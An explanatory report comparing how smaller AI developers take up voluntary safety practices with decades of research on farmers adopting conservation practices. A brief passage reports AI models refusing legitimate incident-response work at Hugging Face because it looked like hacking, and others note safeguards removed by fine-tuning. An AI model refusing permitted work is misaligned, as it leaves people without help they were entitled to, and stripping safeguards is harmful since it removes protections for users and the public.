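# Why smaller AI developers adopt or ignore voluntary safety practices: evidence from farming and from AI

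## Who the smaller AI developers are and which practices are voluntary

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are very large files of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the models on text, images or other data. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models and are called frontier labs. A smaller AI developer is anyone else who trains, alters or releases a model, or builds a product on one. These developers range from companies worth billions of euros to a student with one rented graphics processor.

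A safety practice, meaning a step to reduce harm from an AI system, is voluntary when no law requires the developer to take it. Lawmakers tend to write AI safety duties for the biggest developers, so the same test can be compulsory at one company and optional at another. What smaller developers choose to do matters more as their models improve. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. On some benchmarks, the best open-weight models reach the scores of the best closed models two to five months later, according to figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

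Farming has a much longer record of the same problem. Since the 1930s, governments have asked farmers to take on costs for other people's benefit, and social scientists have studied for decades which farmers agree and why.

### Four groups and what each controls

Mid-sized model makers, such as Mistral, train general-purpose models from scratch and sell access to them. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, has raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, so it is small only compared with the frontier labs. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company trained its newest model on a 10-megawatt computing cluster, which its vice president of science called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". The model scored 41% on one test of coding agents, against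 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

A company in this position controls nearly everything until it releases the weights. Mistral chose the training data for Large 4, held the weights and ran the service through which customers first used the model. It opened the preview on October 6, 2026, and released the weights on October 29. In between, it had security companies, vetted partners and state authorities attack a version with reduced moderation. If they had found something alarming, Mistral could still have retrained the model or withheld the weights. It can't retrain or take back the copies that people have downloaded since the release.

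Small open-weight labs also train their own models, on far less money, and publishing the weights is central to their business. Arcee AI in San Francisco built its entire 2025 line-up, including a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), for about $20 million, salaries included. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reports that the company had $30 million when it started and spent 65% to 70% of its capital on the effort. Its chief executive told the *Wall Street Journal* that almost every leading venture capital firm had turned it down, according to 凤凰网's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026). The company has since raised a large round, but during those months any money spent on safety testing left less for training.

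An open-weight lab gives up most of its control over a model on the day of release. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and they can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) until its refusals disappear. The lab can't see what people do with their copies, and it can't recall them. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, it went back to the earlier version. A lab can't do that for an open-weight model with millions of downloads. After release, the only safeguards left are those the lab built into the model itself, and the most durable may be removing dangerous material from the training data. The paper cites one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power of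 the training run that followed, though it also removed many harmless documents.

People who fine-tune and republish models are by far the most numerous group. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, and over 170,000 of them derive from Alibaba's Qwen family, as 凤凰网 reports. Some republishers retrain a model for a new task, while others only compress or convert it to run on particular hardware. The group includes individuals and some very large companies. The chipmaker AMD published more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, many of them converted versions of other developers' largest models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026).

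Most of these uploads get little use. According to the same report from 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. A safety practice could therefore reach almost all use if a small minority of publishers adopted it. But harm isn't necessarily proportional to downloads. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open-weight text models were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Their publishers are not candidates for a voluntary safety practice. Publishers with no bad intent are more promising, since even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone noticing.

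The remaining group is startups that build products on someone else's model. Harvey, for example, sells law firms software that it has built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A startup like this has no say in how its supplier trained the model and, if the model is closed, never holds the weights. But it controls the instructions the model receives, the filters around it, who its customers are and the logs of what they do. In some respects, this gives it more control than Arcee has after a customer downloads Arcee's model.

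| Group | Example | Training data | Weights | Filters | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized model makers | Mistral | Choose all of it | Hold them until any open release | Run them on their own service | Control their own service, not downloaded copies |
| Small open-weight labs | Arcee AI | Choose all of it | Hold them until release | Can supply them, but users can remove them | Little control after release |
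| Fine-tuners and republishers | AMD | Choose only what they add | Hold their altered version until they publish it | Can supply them, but users can remove them | Little control after release |
| Product startups | Harvey | Choose only what they add, if anything | Hold none if the supplier's model is closed | Run them around the supplier's model | Control the whole product |

### The practices and the work behind them

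Seven practices recur in guidance for AI developers. Several of the examples below come from *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 18 people who build software on existing models and a survey of 86 more.

- A model card is a document published with a model that describes its uses, limits and test results. The writing is quick for a developer who already has results to report; getting them is the real work.
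- Safety testing before release means trying to make the model misbehave. At the cheap end, one interviewee picked some questions at random and read the answers. Others built test sets with outside experts or had a second model grade the output. An open-weight developer should also fine-tune a copy on harmful material and test that, since users can do the same.
- Input and output filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. One interviewee wrote simple text-matching rules to strip out private information, and another ran every answer through Llama Guard, a free moderation model from Meta. Someone has to set the filter up and then keep correcting it when it blocks the wrong things.
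- Monitoring means logging prompts and answers after launch and having a person look at the alerts. It costs staff time for as long as the product is on sale.
- Incident reporting means recording cases in which the system did harm and telling someone outside the company. It needs a channel for complaints, a person to investigate them and a willingness to publish bad news. The public AI Incident Database held 874 cases when Gao and colleagues downloaded it.
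- Security of weights means keeping the model file from thieves, through encryption, restricted access and storage on the developer's own machines. For an open-weight lab the job ends at release.
- A published safety policy sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Keeping to one can take a whole department. A frontier developer's framework that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has put online includes qualified evaluation teams, independent outside evaluators, monitoring after launch, reports on each model and named people responsible for each risk.

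Not every developer can do all seven practices. Arcee can't monitor a model running on a customer's own computers, and Harvey can't secure weights that OpenAI holds. Scoring every developer on the full list will make some look careless about things they can't control.

Some developers would also dispute that more filtering is always safer. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, Hugging Face's staff turned to Anthropic's models for help responding. Nolan reports that those models refused much of the work because it looked like hacking, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral now advertises Large 4 partly as a model that will do such work. For a developer that sells to security teams, a strict filter reduces sales and takes engineering time to build, so the developer can make a reasonable case against it.

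### From hearing of a practice to keeping it up

A developer can relate to any of these practices in four ways. Awareness is knowing that the practice exists and what it is for. Endorsement is saying that it is a good idea, in a survey answer or by signing a pledge. First use is doing it once, such as testing one model before a launch. Continued use is still doing it three releases later, when the person who cared most about it may have left. Only the last two involve any work, and full adoption means carrying out a practice and keeping it up.

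Developers can endorse a practice far more often than they use it. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 97% of respondents rated checking the content of fine-tuning data as very or extremely important. Of the 18 interviewees, nine described doing something to ensure the quality of their data, and three described studying its content at the outset. The survey respondents and interviewees were different people, and interviewees may not have mentioned routine steps, so these figures don't measure the gap exactly. They do suggest that a high approval rating is weak evidence that developers follow a practice.

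Counting signatures has the same weakness and a few others. One example is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code's safety chapter asks developers, among other things, to assess risks before a model goes on the market and to monitor them through the model's life. An executive can sign the code in a few minutes, but monitoring requires staff for years, and a count of signatories includes firms that stop doing it or never start. The safety chapter also applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, so a small developer could sign the whole code in good faith without ever making a model that the chapter covers.

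Public documents can also understate a developer's safety work. Casper and colleagues searched developers' technical reports for mentions of safeguards and warned that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. A five-person lab, for example, may run sensible tests without writing them up.

Farm researchers ran into this problem early, and their way of handling it is worth copying. In *Adoption of agricultural conservation practices in the United States*, Prokopy, Floress and colleagues (2019) reviewed American studies from 1982 to 2017. They found 172 studies of whether farmers adopted conservation practices or were willing to. They excluded the 21 that looked only at willingness and kept only quantitative studies of what farmers actually did.

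### The farm practices and why they make a comparison

A conservation practice is a farming method that reduces soil loss or pollution. A typical one is planting a cover crop such as rye after the harvest, mostly to hold the soil in place until spring. Others include fertiliser plans based on soil tests, additives that keep nitrogen from leaching into groundwater, and moving cattle between pastures so that the grass recovers. In the United States, the federal Soil Conservation Service began promoting such methods on private land in the 1930s. Prokopy and colleagues write that most watersheds still have too few practices in the right places to improve water quality as much as conservation agencies want.

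Researchers have also done similar studies of food safety and machinery safety on farms. Food-safety practices on fruit and vegetable farms include testing irrigation water, providing hand-washing stations for pickers and keeping records that let a buyer trace a bad batch. The standard example in machinery safety is the rollover bar, a steel frame that keeps an overturning tractor from crushing its driver. The rollover bar fits the AI case less well than the other practices because it usually protects the farmer who pays for it or a family member.

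Governments have mostly relied on advice and money to spread these practices. Extension agents are advisers who bring research findings to farmers and help apply them. They are usually on a public salary, and in the United States they are often attached to a state university. Cost-share is a public payment that covers part of the cost of a practice. The best-known American scheme, the Environmental Quality Incentives Program, pays farmers who volunteer to carry out particular conservation practices. Smaller AI developers have nothing on this scale, although model-sharing websites, investors and large customers could do some of the same work.

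Farming and AI development are comparable because both have many independent operators, most of them small, and similar incentives. The operator spends money and time on the practice, through seed and lost hours on a farm or salaries and delayed launches at an AI company. Much of the benefit goes to strangers, such as a town that draws its water downstream or a person whom a fraudster would otherwise have cheated with the help of a chatbot. Economists call this sort of harm to others a negative externality, and they expect people left alone to do too little about it. Outsiders also have trouble seeing what the operator does. An inspector who visits a farm in June can't tell how much fertiliser the farmer applied in April. Someone who downloads a model can run it, but usually can't find out what the developer removed from the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked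 at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The clearest limit to the comparison is that a model file, unlike a field, can be copied to a thousand computers within a day.

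## Theories of adoption and what they predict for a small developer

Farm researchers have offered four main explanations for why people adopt a new practice or ignore it. They concern how news of the practice spreads, whether it pays, how easily someone can try it out, and who suffers when nobody acts. These explanations suggest different ways of getting a small AI developer to test its models.

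### Word of mouth and hybrid corn

Much of the research on how practices spread goes back to a study of hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines. Hybrid corn usually yields more than ordinary corn, but farmers have to buy seed each year instead of saving it from their harvest. In 1942 the sociologist Bryce Ryan sent a research assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers in two Iowa communities, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*.

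In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross (1943) found that farmers first heard about hybrid seed from salesmen but mostly tried it because of their neighbours. The number of farmers starting each year followed a bell-shaped curve. Iowa went from experimental plots to almost universal use in a little over ten years, yet some farmers started ten years or more after others. The evidence on neighbours is weaker than the evidence on timing, because farmers were recalling decisions that many had made years earlier. A farmer who credited his neighbour may only have noticed the neighbour's crop while everyone was switching. Researchers have since run field experiments to separate neighbours' influence from this kind of coincidence.

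*How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, an early guide to the subject, reports that most people learn of new ideas from newspapers, radio and other mass media, but that salesmen are important when the idea involves a commercial product. This matters for AI because only some safety practices involve a product. A company that sells filters has a reason to contact a startup about them, but no salesman has a commission to earn by promoting model cards.

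The sociologist Everett Rogers built such studies into a general theory in *Diffusion of Innovations*. Two later works draw on his definitions: Pannell, Marshall and colleagues (2006), in *Understanding and promoting adoption of conservation practices by rural landholders*, and Kuehne, Llewellyn and colleagues (2011), in *ADOPT*. The theory has five attributes that speed up or slow down adoption:

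- Relative advantage is how much better the practice seems than whatever it replaces. The operator's own judgement counts here, whatever an expert might calculate.
- Compatibility is how well the practice fits the equipment, skills and values that the operator already has.
- Complexity is how hard the practice seems to understand and use.
- Trialability is how far someone can experiment with it on a small scale.
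- Observability is how visible the results are to other people.

By these measures, small developers should adopt input filters easily, and well before incident reporting. A startup can run a filter on 1% of its traffic, read what it blocked and turn it off the same afternoon. A developer can't admit to a failure on a trial basis, and if an incident report prevents a repeat at another company, nobody sees the benefit. The theory also predicts that many small developers will wait until a developer they know has gone first.

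Rogers also sorted people into types, from innovators to laggards. Pannell and colleagues object that a farmer who is early with one practice needn't be early with the next, because practices suit some farms better than others. Similarly, a developer that publishes no model cards may be well ahead of others in using filters.

### Profit and the S-shaped curve

The economist Zvi Griliches studied the same seed and gave most of the credit to profit. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the spread of the seed in each state and in smaller districts:

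P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P(t) is the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in year t, K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, b is the speed of the climb and a sets the starting date. The share climbs from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years if b is 1, and in eight years if b is 0.5. Griliches could then ask why the start, speed and ceiling differed so much between places.

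When a district started adopting hybrid corn depended heavily on seed companies. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and they went first to the places where they could sell the most seed. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) dates the start to the year a district had 10% of its corn land planted with hybrids. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948. Good hybrids for the South hardly existed until the mid-1940s, so the late start there reflected a lack of suitable seed rather than reluctance among farmers.

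How quickly farmers adopted hybrids depended on how much they stood to gain. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more almost everywhere, which is worth more on good land. A 15% increase adds nine bushels to an acre that yields 60, but only three to an acre that yields 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more from switching. The share of corn land eventually planted with hybrids followed the same pattern. Nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt was under hybrids by 1959, but the share levelled off at 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, because the seed wasn't profitable on poor land there.

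Griliches accepted that personality and education might decide which farmer in a district adopted first. He thought these differences mostly cancelled out across whole regions, and he tried and failed to explain the gaps between states with an index of living standards. He also admitted that the two kinds of explanation are hard to tell apart, because poor farmers and poor corn land tend to be found in the same places.

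Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes the early part of this story. Griliches took his yield figures from sources dated 1940 and later, after Iowa's first adopters had already chosen. Sutch went back to field tests that Iowa farmers ran from 1926 to 1940. Hybrids beat ordinary corn by at least 1% in all but two of 166 comparisons, but higher yields did not necessarily mean higher profits, and Sutch finds no clear economic advantage as of 1936. He credits the early uptake to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still held a stake in it. Then, during the droughts of 1934 and 1936, one hybrid visibly held up better than the corn around it. Sutch's evidence is about Iowa in the first few years, so it barely affects Griliches's account of why Alabama moved more slowly than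 Iowa. It suggests that a determined promoter or a visible disaster can get a practice started before anyone has shown that it is profitable.

The profit account predicts that AI developers selling to hospitals or banks will start testing their models earlier than those selling to hobbyists, because cautious buyers reward testing. A developer with many customers can spread the cost of a test over more revenue, much as a large farm could earn more from the new seed. Companies that make safety tools will also serve the biggest markets first, so a small lab working in a less common language may have nothing suitable to buy. If a practice is unprofitable for half of all developers, its use will level off at around half, however well developers understand it.

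### Trying a practice before committing to it

Griliches noticed that almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrids in his first year. Pannell and colleagues, a group of Australian social scientists, make this caution central to their account of adoption. In their account, a landholder becomes aware of a practice, collects information, tries it on a small area, expands it if the trial goes well, and keeps reviewing it afterwards. The landholder depends on what other people say until the trial begins, when personal experience usually starts to count for more.

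In this account, adoption depends mainly on two properties of the practice. Relative advantage determines how many people eventually adopt it, and trialability affects how easily they come to adopt it. Relative advantage includes profit, but also risk, free time and standing among neighbours. Some Australian farmers resisted sowing without ploughing partly because they thought a field without straight furrows looked untidy.

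The Australian record fits reasonably well. Reduced ploughing and spreading lime on acid soil both pay in the medium term in many places, and farmers adopted them over very large areas. Reduced ploughing relies on herbicides such as glyphosate, and one study cited by Pannell and colleagues estimated that a fall in glyphosate's price relative to diesel halved the time farmers took to adopt reduced ploughing. Planting deep-rooted perennials to stop salt from rising through the soil seldom pays in drier areas, and farmers there have planted far too few to make much difference.

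A trial can also fail to show whether a practice works. This happens with salt because the water that carries it moves slowly and underground. A farmer testing whether planting controls salt would have to plant a large area and wait years, with no comparable untreated field to measure against. Many farmers came to believe that controlling salt on their own land depended on their neighbours. This was often untrue, but they still believed it after more than a decade of experience. Someone in that position can reject a useful practice, or keep up a useless one, in good faith.

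Pre-release safety testing has some of the same problems. It is trialable in the narrow sense that a developer can easily run a test on one model. But a clean result could mean either that the model is safe or that the test was poor, and a year without incidents after launch is consistent with both. A developer can learn much more in a week from a filter that blocks recognisable scams, because it can see what the filter blocked.

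Kuehne and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2006 review, turned this account into a forecasting tool called ADOPT. The user answers questions about a practice and a group of farmers, and the tool estimates the highest share of those farmers likely to adopt the practice and how many years they will take to reach that share. The 2011 version was a spreadsheet with 21 questions. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that helped to build the tool, now lists 22 inputs. The table groups the original 21 questions and adds a likely answer for one AI practice.

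| What the questions cover | Inputs | Likely answer for pre-release testing by small developers |
|---|---|---|
| How well placed the group is to learn | Membership of relevant groups, use of paid advisers, existing skills, awareness | Few have a safety specialist or an adviser to call |
| How easy the practice is to learn about | Small-scale trial, complexity, visibility to others | Easy to try on one model, hard to interpret, mostly invisible to outsiders |
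| What would motivate the group | Scale of the business that could benefit, planning horizon, desire for profit, concern for the environment, dislike of risk, short-term shortage of money | Small scale, short horizon, often little cash |
| What the practice offers | Upfront cost, reversibility, profit and how soon it comes, effect on risk, environmental effect and how soon it comes, convenience | Cost and delay now, uncertain sales later, easy to stop |

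The inputs in the first two rows affect only how long adoption takes, while those in the last two also affect its final level. If that holds for AI, training courses and workshops will speed up the adoption of practices that developers would have taken up anyway, but they won't get developers to adopt a practice whose drawbacks for them outweigh its benefits.

ADOPT's numbers come from farming, so its forecasts for AI developers would mean little. Even for farms, there was little evidence for the tool in 2011. Eleven regional co-ordinators tried it on 28 projects and found its explanations plausible, though one called the predicted adoption speeds "depressing". Their responses show that informed people could believe the forecasts, but not whether the forecasts were accurate. The team was still checking the tool against past cases. *Predicting farmer uptake of new agricultural practices* (Kuehne,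 Llewellyn and colleagues, 2017) presents a later version.

The questions are more useful than the numbers because they focus on the practice itself. Pannell, in *Reviews of research on agricultural adoption*, lists 36 reviews of the subject and complains that much of the research concentrates on the people and neglects what they are being asked to do. Pannell (2006) had already argued that where the payment needed to get farmers to adopt a practice would exceed the environmental benefit, it may be better to develop one that is easier to adopt. For AI, that would mean spending less effort on persuading small labs to run a slow, expensive test and more on making the test quick and cheap.

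### Small farms in the Dust Bowl

These accounts do little to explain why an operator who understands a practice would decline it because other people would get most of the benefit. Many farmers on the Great Plains were in this position in the 1930s, when drought and wind stripped the topsoil from millions of acres. Hansen and Libecap (2003), in *Small Farms, Externalities, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s*, argue that the small size of the farms made the damage much worse.

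Fine dust could travel hundreds of miles, but most of the moving soil was heavier sand that hopped or rolled along the ground and buried crops on neighbouring land. The main defence was strip fallow, in which a farmer left bands of land unplanted at right angles to the wind, usually with last year's wheat stubble still standing. The bands slowed the wind and caught the sand, but the farmer lost a crop on them. Much of the protection went to the land downwind, which was often the same farmer's next field on a large farm but more likely a neighbour's on a small one.

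Neglect on one farm also weakened the neighbours' incentive to protect their own land. Sand from a bare farm could cover the fallow strips next door, so a farmer might give up a crop to protect a field and still lose the field. Fully controlling wind erosion required joint action over 50,000 to 500,000 acres, but about two-thirds of the farms in the region were under 500 acres, largely because the government had given out the land in small plots.

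Hansen and Libecap tested this in several ways. In a 1936 survey of 263 North Dakota farms, the smallest left 9% of their cropland fallow and the largest 22%, although the sizes in between didn't rise in a steady line. They then used census figures from 1930 to 1964 for the counties that grew the most crops, and estimated this equation:

fallow share = a + b₁(average farm size) + b₂(average farm size)² + b₃(spread of farm sizes) + error

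For 1935, it gives a fallow share of 14% in a county where farms averaged 512 acres and 24% where they averaged 758. Counties with a wide mix of farm sizes had less fallow, which fits the idea that small farms discouraged their larger neighbours from leaving land fallow. A separate analysis of 1934 erosion maps, which accounted for rainfall, wind and sandy soil, put the chance of severe erosion at 26% in a county with the average share of land under cultivation and at 58% in one where farmers cultivated all the land.

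Comparing different counties could confuse the effect of farm size with that of climate, since fallow also saves moisture and farms may have been larger where the land was drier. Hansen and Libecap partly deal with this by comparing each county with itself over time. The estimated effect of an extra 100 acres drops from about four percentage points in 1935 to under two for the whole period, but it doesn't disappear.

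The government first tried to persuade farmers. From 1934 the Soil Conservation Service set up 79 demonstration areas to show what the methods could do, but the response disappointed its officials. In one Texas area, the farms that took part averaged 629 acres, while those that didn't averaged 418. The records are few, but they show the same pattern as the census.

States began creating soil conservation districts in 1937, some covering nearly 600,000 acres. A district could impose rules on all its farmers if a majority of them voted for it. Its supervisors could go onto a neglected farm, do the work themselves and charge the owner the cost plus 5%. Districts also provided equipment, seed, fencing and staff to farmers who signed five-year contracts. Federal conservation payments, worth $162 per applicant in 1939, stopped for anyone whose land was a danger to the neighbours. In Montana, the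 farmers who petitioned for three of the districts had somewhat larger farms than average, as one would expect if they wanted to stop sand blowing in from other people's land.

By 1964 the fallow share in the four North Dakota counties had risen from about 15% to 28%, and later droughts did much less damage. It is hard to say how much of that the districts achieved, because farms also grew a great deal over the same years. The districts also introduced compulsion, free help and money all at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of each.

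The argument predicts that small AI developers will do less about safety than large ones, even if they are equally well informed and equally decent, because they bear less of the harm they might cause. It also predicts that demonstrations and appeals will persuade mainly the larger firms, and that careless firms will hurt careful ones wherever an incident at one firm reduces sales for all.

### The decision as an inequality

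A developer who thinks only of the firm's interest adopts a practice if:

avoided own loss + expected gain from buyers > money + staff time + delay

The firm's own avoided loss is s × Δp × L, where L is the total harm from an incident, Δp is how much the practice lowers its yearly probability, and s is the share of the harm that falls on the firm through lawsuits, refunds and lost business. Hansen and Libecap's argument is about s, and Griliches's is about the size of the two sides. Pannell and colleagues would add that every term is the developer's own guess, which word of mouth can change.

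Suppose a company with 12 employees is considering a safety test before it releases a model. The test would cost $40,000 in fees and staff time, and the launch delay would cost another $60,000 in lost sales. Testing would cut the chance of a $30 million incident over the next year from 2% to 1%, and the company would bear 3% of that loss. Because some buyers prefer tested models, testing would also bring the company an expected $45,000.

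| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided harm | 1% × $30 million = $300,000 | 3% × $300,000 = $9,000 |
| Gain from buyers | Not counted, since rivals may lose the same sales | $45,000 |
| Total gain | $300,000 | $54,000 |
| Cost of the test | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Worth doing? | Yes | No |

The test's benefit to society is three times its cost, but the company declines to run it. Suppose several developers share testing tools, which reduces the total cost, including the delay, to $35,000. The company now comes out $19,000 ahead, so it runs the test, even though its concern for strangers has not increased.

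Delay, buyer demand and liability also affect the decision. If someone paid the entire $40,000 bill but the launch was still delayed, the company would lose $60,000 from the delay and gain $54,000, so it would still say no. If buyers didn't care about testing, the company would decline even the $35,000 version, because its own share of the harm is only $9,000. If only liability changed and the buyers' $45,000 stayed the same, the company's share of the harm would have to rise from 3% to just over 18% to make the original $100,000 test worthwhile.

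Real developers don't all reason this way. Pannell and colleagues point out that many Australian landholders fenced off streams at their own expense, and some founders of AI companies would pay for a test out of conscience. But for most of the farmers, such spending stayed small relative to the business. Developers with ethical motives may be more willing to publish a model card than to accept a two-month delay.

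### Where AI development differs from farming

The learning account depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. Farmers usually can, since one who skips a cover crop this year can plant one next year, but a developer cannot recall weights it has already released. This weakens the prediction that developers will gradually learn good practice, since the developer of an open-weight model may learn of a problem too late to fix it. This also strengthens the spillover prediction, because downloaded copies can keep doing harm after the company has moved on or closed. A startup that runs its product on its own servers is closer to the farmer's position, because it can add a filter the day after an incident.

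Serious harm from a model may also come from one rare event, whereas soil washes away a little every year. In the invented example, a developer that never tests has a 90% chance of getting through five years without an incident, and one that always tests has a 95% chance. Neither could tell from its own history whether testing works, and neither could a friend at another company. That weakens both the learning account and the part of diffusion theory that depends on seeing a neighbour's results. Among 1,000 such developers, though, testing would prevent about ten incidents a year, so pooled records could show that it works. A single well-known disaster might also speed adoption, as the 1936 drought did for hybrid corn, though developers would then prepare for that particular disaster.

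Dust Bowl farmers had a reason to bind themselves that AI developers mostly lack, because their sand blew onto each other's land. A farmer who voted for a conservation district got protection from his neighbours' sand in return for controlling his own. The harm an AI developer causes falls mostly on outsiders, and its rivals suffer only if customers start to distrust all developers. AI looks more like the Australian cases in which salt from high ground damages the farms below. The prediction of under-adoption is as strong as before, but there is less reason to expect small developers to vote for rules that bind them.

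Dependence on a few suppliers, by contrast, may speed adoption. An official in 1930s Montana complained that dealing with thousands of separate landowners slowed everything down. Many AI startups depend on a handful of model makers, and most publishers of open models depend on Hugging Face. If one of these suppliers builds a filter into its service or a set of test questions into its upload page, thousands of developers may take up the practice without deciding to. This strengthens Griliches's point that the seed companies determined when adoption could begin, and weakens the prediction that practices spread slowly from neighbour to neighbour. A flaw in the supplier's filter would also reach all of these developers at once.

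AI safety practices also go out of date quickly. Hybrid corn had over ten years to spread through Iowa, but a test built around last year's methods of tricking a model may miss this year's. If a practice changes while it is still spreading, its S-shaped adoption curve may never reach its ceiling. The developer also has to keep paying. If a test stays useful for only four months, the company in the example needs three a year for the same protection, and even at $35,000 each they cost $105,000 against a gain of $54,000. That strengthens the prediction that larger firms will adopt more, since they can spread the repeated cost over more sales. Hybrid corn suggests a partial solution to this problem. Sutch reports that newer hybrids kept improving by about 1.16 bushels per acre a year for over half a century, and farmers got these improvements with the fresh seed they bought each season. AI labs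 could get improvements the same way from a filter that its supplier updates, but not from a testing procedure that each lab maintains itself.

AI agents can now do much of the work of writing test cases, running them and drafting a model card. The profit account predicts more adoption as that work gets cheaper, just as cheaper herbicide sped up the move away from ploughing. The savings should help small developers most, since they have the fewest people to spare, which weakens the prediction that they will lag behind. But other costs remain. If agents did $35,000 of the $40,000 of work in the invented example, the total cost would fall to $65,000, and the company would still decline to run the test. It would run the test only if agents also cut the cost of the delay by nearly a fifth.

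## What farmers and AI developers say in surveys and interviews

Several of the theories predict that large operators adopt more than small ones, and that operators adopt sooner when they expect to profit from a practice. Surveys and interviews are one way to test these predictions. Researchers have surveyed American farmers since the early 1980s, mostly with postal questionnaires. Research on AI developers began only around 2019 and relies mostly on interviews.

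### Adding up 93 farm studies

In a typical farm study, a researcher mails farmers in one or more counties a questionnaire about whether they use a practice such as cover crops, and about their acreage, income, opinions and sources of advice. The researcher uses a statistical model to estimate which of these factors are associated with using the practice. A single study can produce dozens of estimates, each linking one factor to one practice.

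Prokopy and colleagues gathered 5,417 of these results for their review of 35 years of American research. They used 93 studies, 92 of them in the main analysis. For each factor, this analysis counted how many results showed a statistically significant positive link with adoption, a significant negative link, or neither, a method called vote counting. A result is significant if chance alone would produce one that strong no more than 5% of the time. Overall, 76% of the results were not significant, 17% were positive and 7% were negative.

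If none of the factors affected adoption, about 5% of results would still be statistically significant, split evenly between positive and negative. The positive results are far too common to be due to chance, but most tests of popular explanations for adoption found no significant effect.

Vote counts have a weakness because a survey of 100 farmers can easily miss a modest link. The team therefore added a sign test, which uses only the direction of each estimate. If a factor made no difference, its estimates would fall on the expected side of zero about half the time. For farm size, 64% of 194 estimates fell on the expected side, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 70%. The whole interval is above 50%, so farm size passes the test.

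The first nine factors in this table passed the sign test and the last four failed it.

| Factor | Results counted | Significant and positive | Significant and negative | Estimates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the practice to raise yields | 29 | 8 | 0 | 90% |
| Has steep, erodible or otherwise vulnerable land | 211 | 56 | 14 | 82% |
| Knows about the practice or programme | 58 | 13 | 2 | 79% |
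| Has used a closely related practice | 54 | 14 | 0 | 73% |
| Seeks or uses information | 360 | 80 | 10 | 69% |
| Has a higher income | 130 | 16 | 5 | 69% |
| Uses other conservation practices | 258 | 57 | 12 | 68% |
| Has a larger farm | 253 | 63 | 10 | 64% |
| Has a good opinion of the practice or programme | 378 | 98 | 43 | 63% |
| Is aware of the harm farming does | 249 | 28 | 18 | 52% |
| Owns the land or has a secure lease | 284 | 26 | 20 | 50% |
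| Belongs to an organisation | 109 | 14 | 10 | 49% |
| Faces higher input costs (expected to reduce adoption) | 106 | 14 | 16 | 49% |

Many of these results come from the same questionnaires, so they are not fully independent and the intervals are probably too narrow. This matters most for factors with few studies, such as expected yield, whose 90% figure is based on five studies, compared with about fifty for farm size.

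The factors that passed the sign test mostly concern the practice itself or the farmer's own land and business. Farmers who know about a particular practice are more likely to use it, but knowing that farming pollutes rivers is barely associated with adoption. A good opinion of the practice also predicts adoption better than general concern for the environment, which only just reached the test's threshold. The result on awareness of harm comes from only five studies, but it offers little support for campaigns about the damage farms do.

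Membership of an organisation also made no consistent difference. Prokopy and colleagues suggest that this is because many farm organisations don't promote conservation.

The surveys provide surprisingly little evidence on cost. The "input cost" row, which covers what farmers paid for things like labour and machinery, shows no pattern across four studies, and it doesn't measure whether farmers thought a practice was expensive. A few studies came closer to measuring this. In one that Prokopy and colleagues cite, farmers who worried about getting the necessary equipment were less likely to test their soil or follow a nutrient plan. But according to the review, researchers have put too little effort into measuring barriers. After 35 years of surveys, there is a fair amount of evidence on which factors are associated with adoption, but much less on what farmers think hinders it.

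### Where the farm reviews disagree

*Why farmers adopt best management practice in the United States* (Baumgart-Getz, Prokopy and Floress, 2012) combines the results of 46 studies from 1982 to 2007, including surveys of 40 and 27,000 farmers. A vote count would give those two surveys equal weight. The paper instead converts the results to a common scale of how strongly each factor is associated with adoption, then averages them, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The factors with the largest effects were access to good information, financial capacity, and connections with conservation agencies or local networks of farmers.

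Both reviews support the importance of information, but they seem to disagree about groups, probably because they measured different things. Prokopy and colleagues counted membership of any organisation, whereas Baumgart-Getz and colleagues looked at contact with agency staff, neighbouring farmers and watershed groups. Such contact may matter more than membership. The later review also found that adoption was consistently linked with income but not with capital, meaning assets and access to credit.

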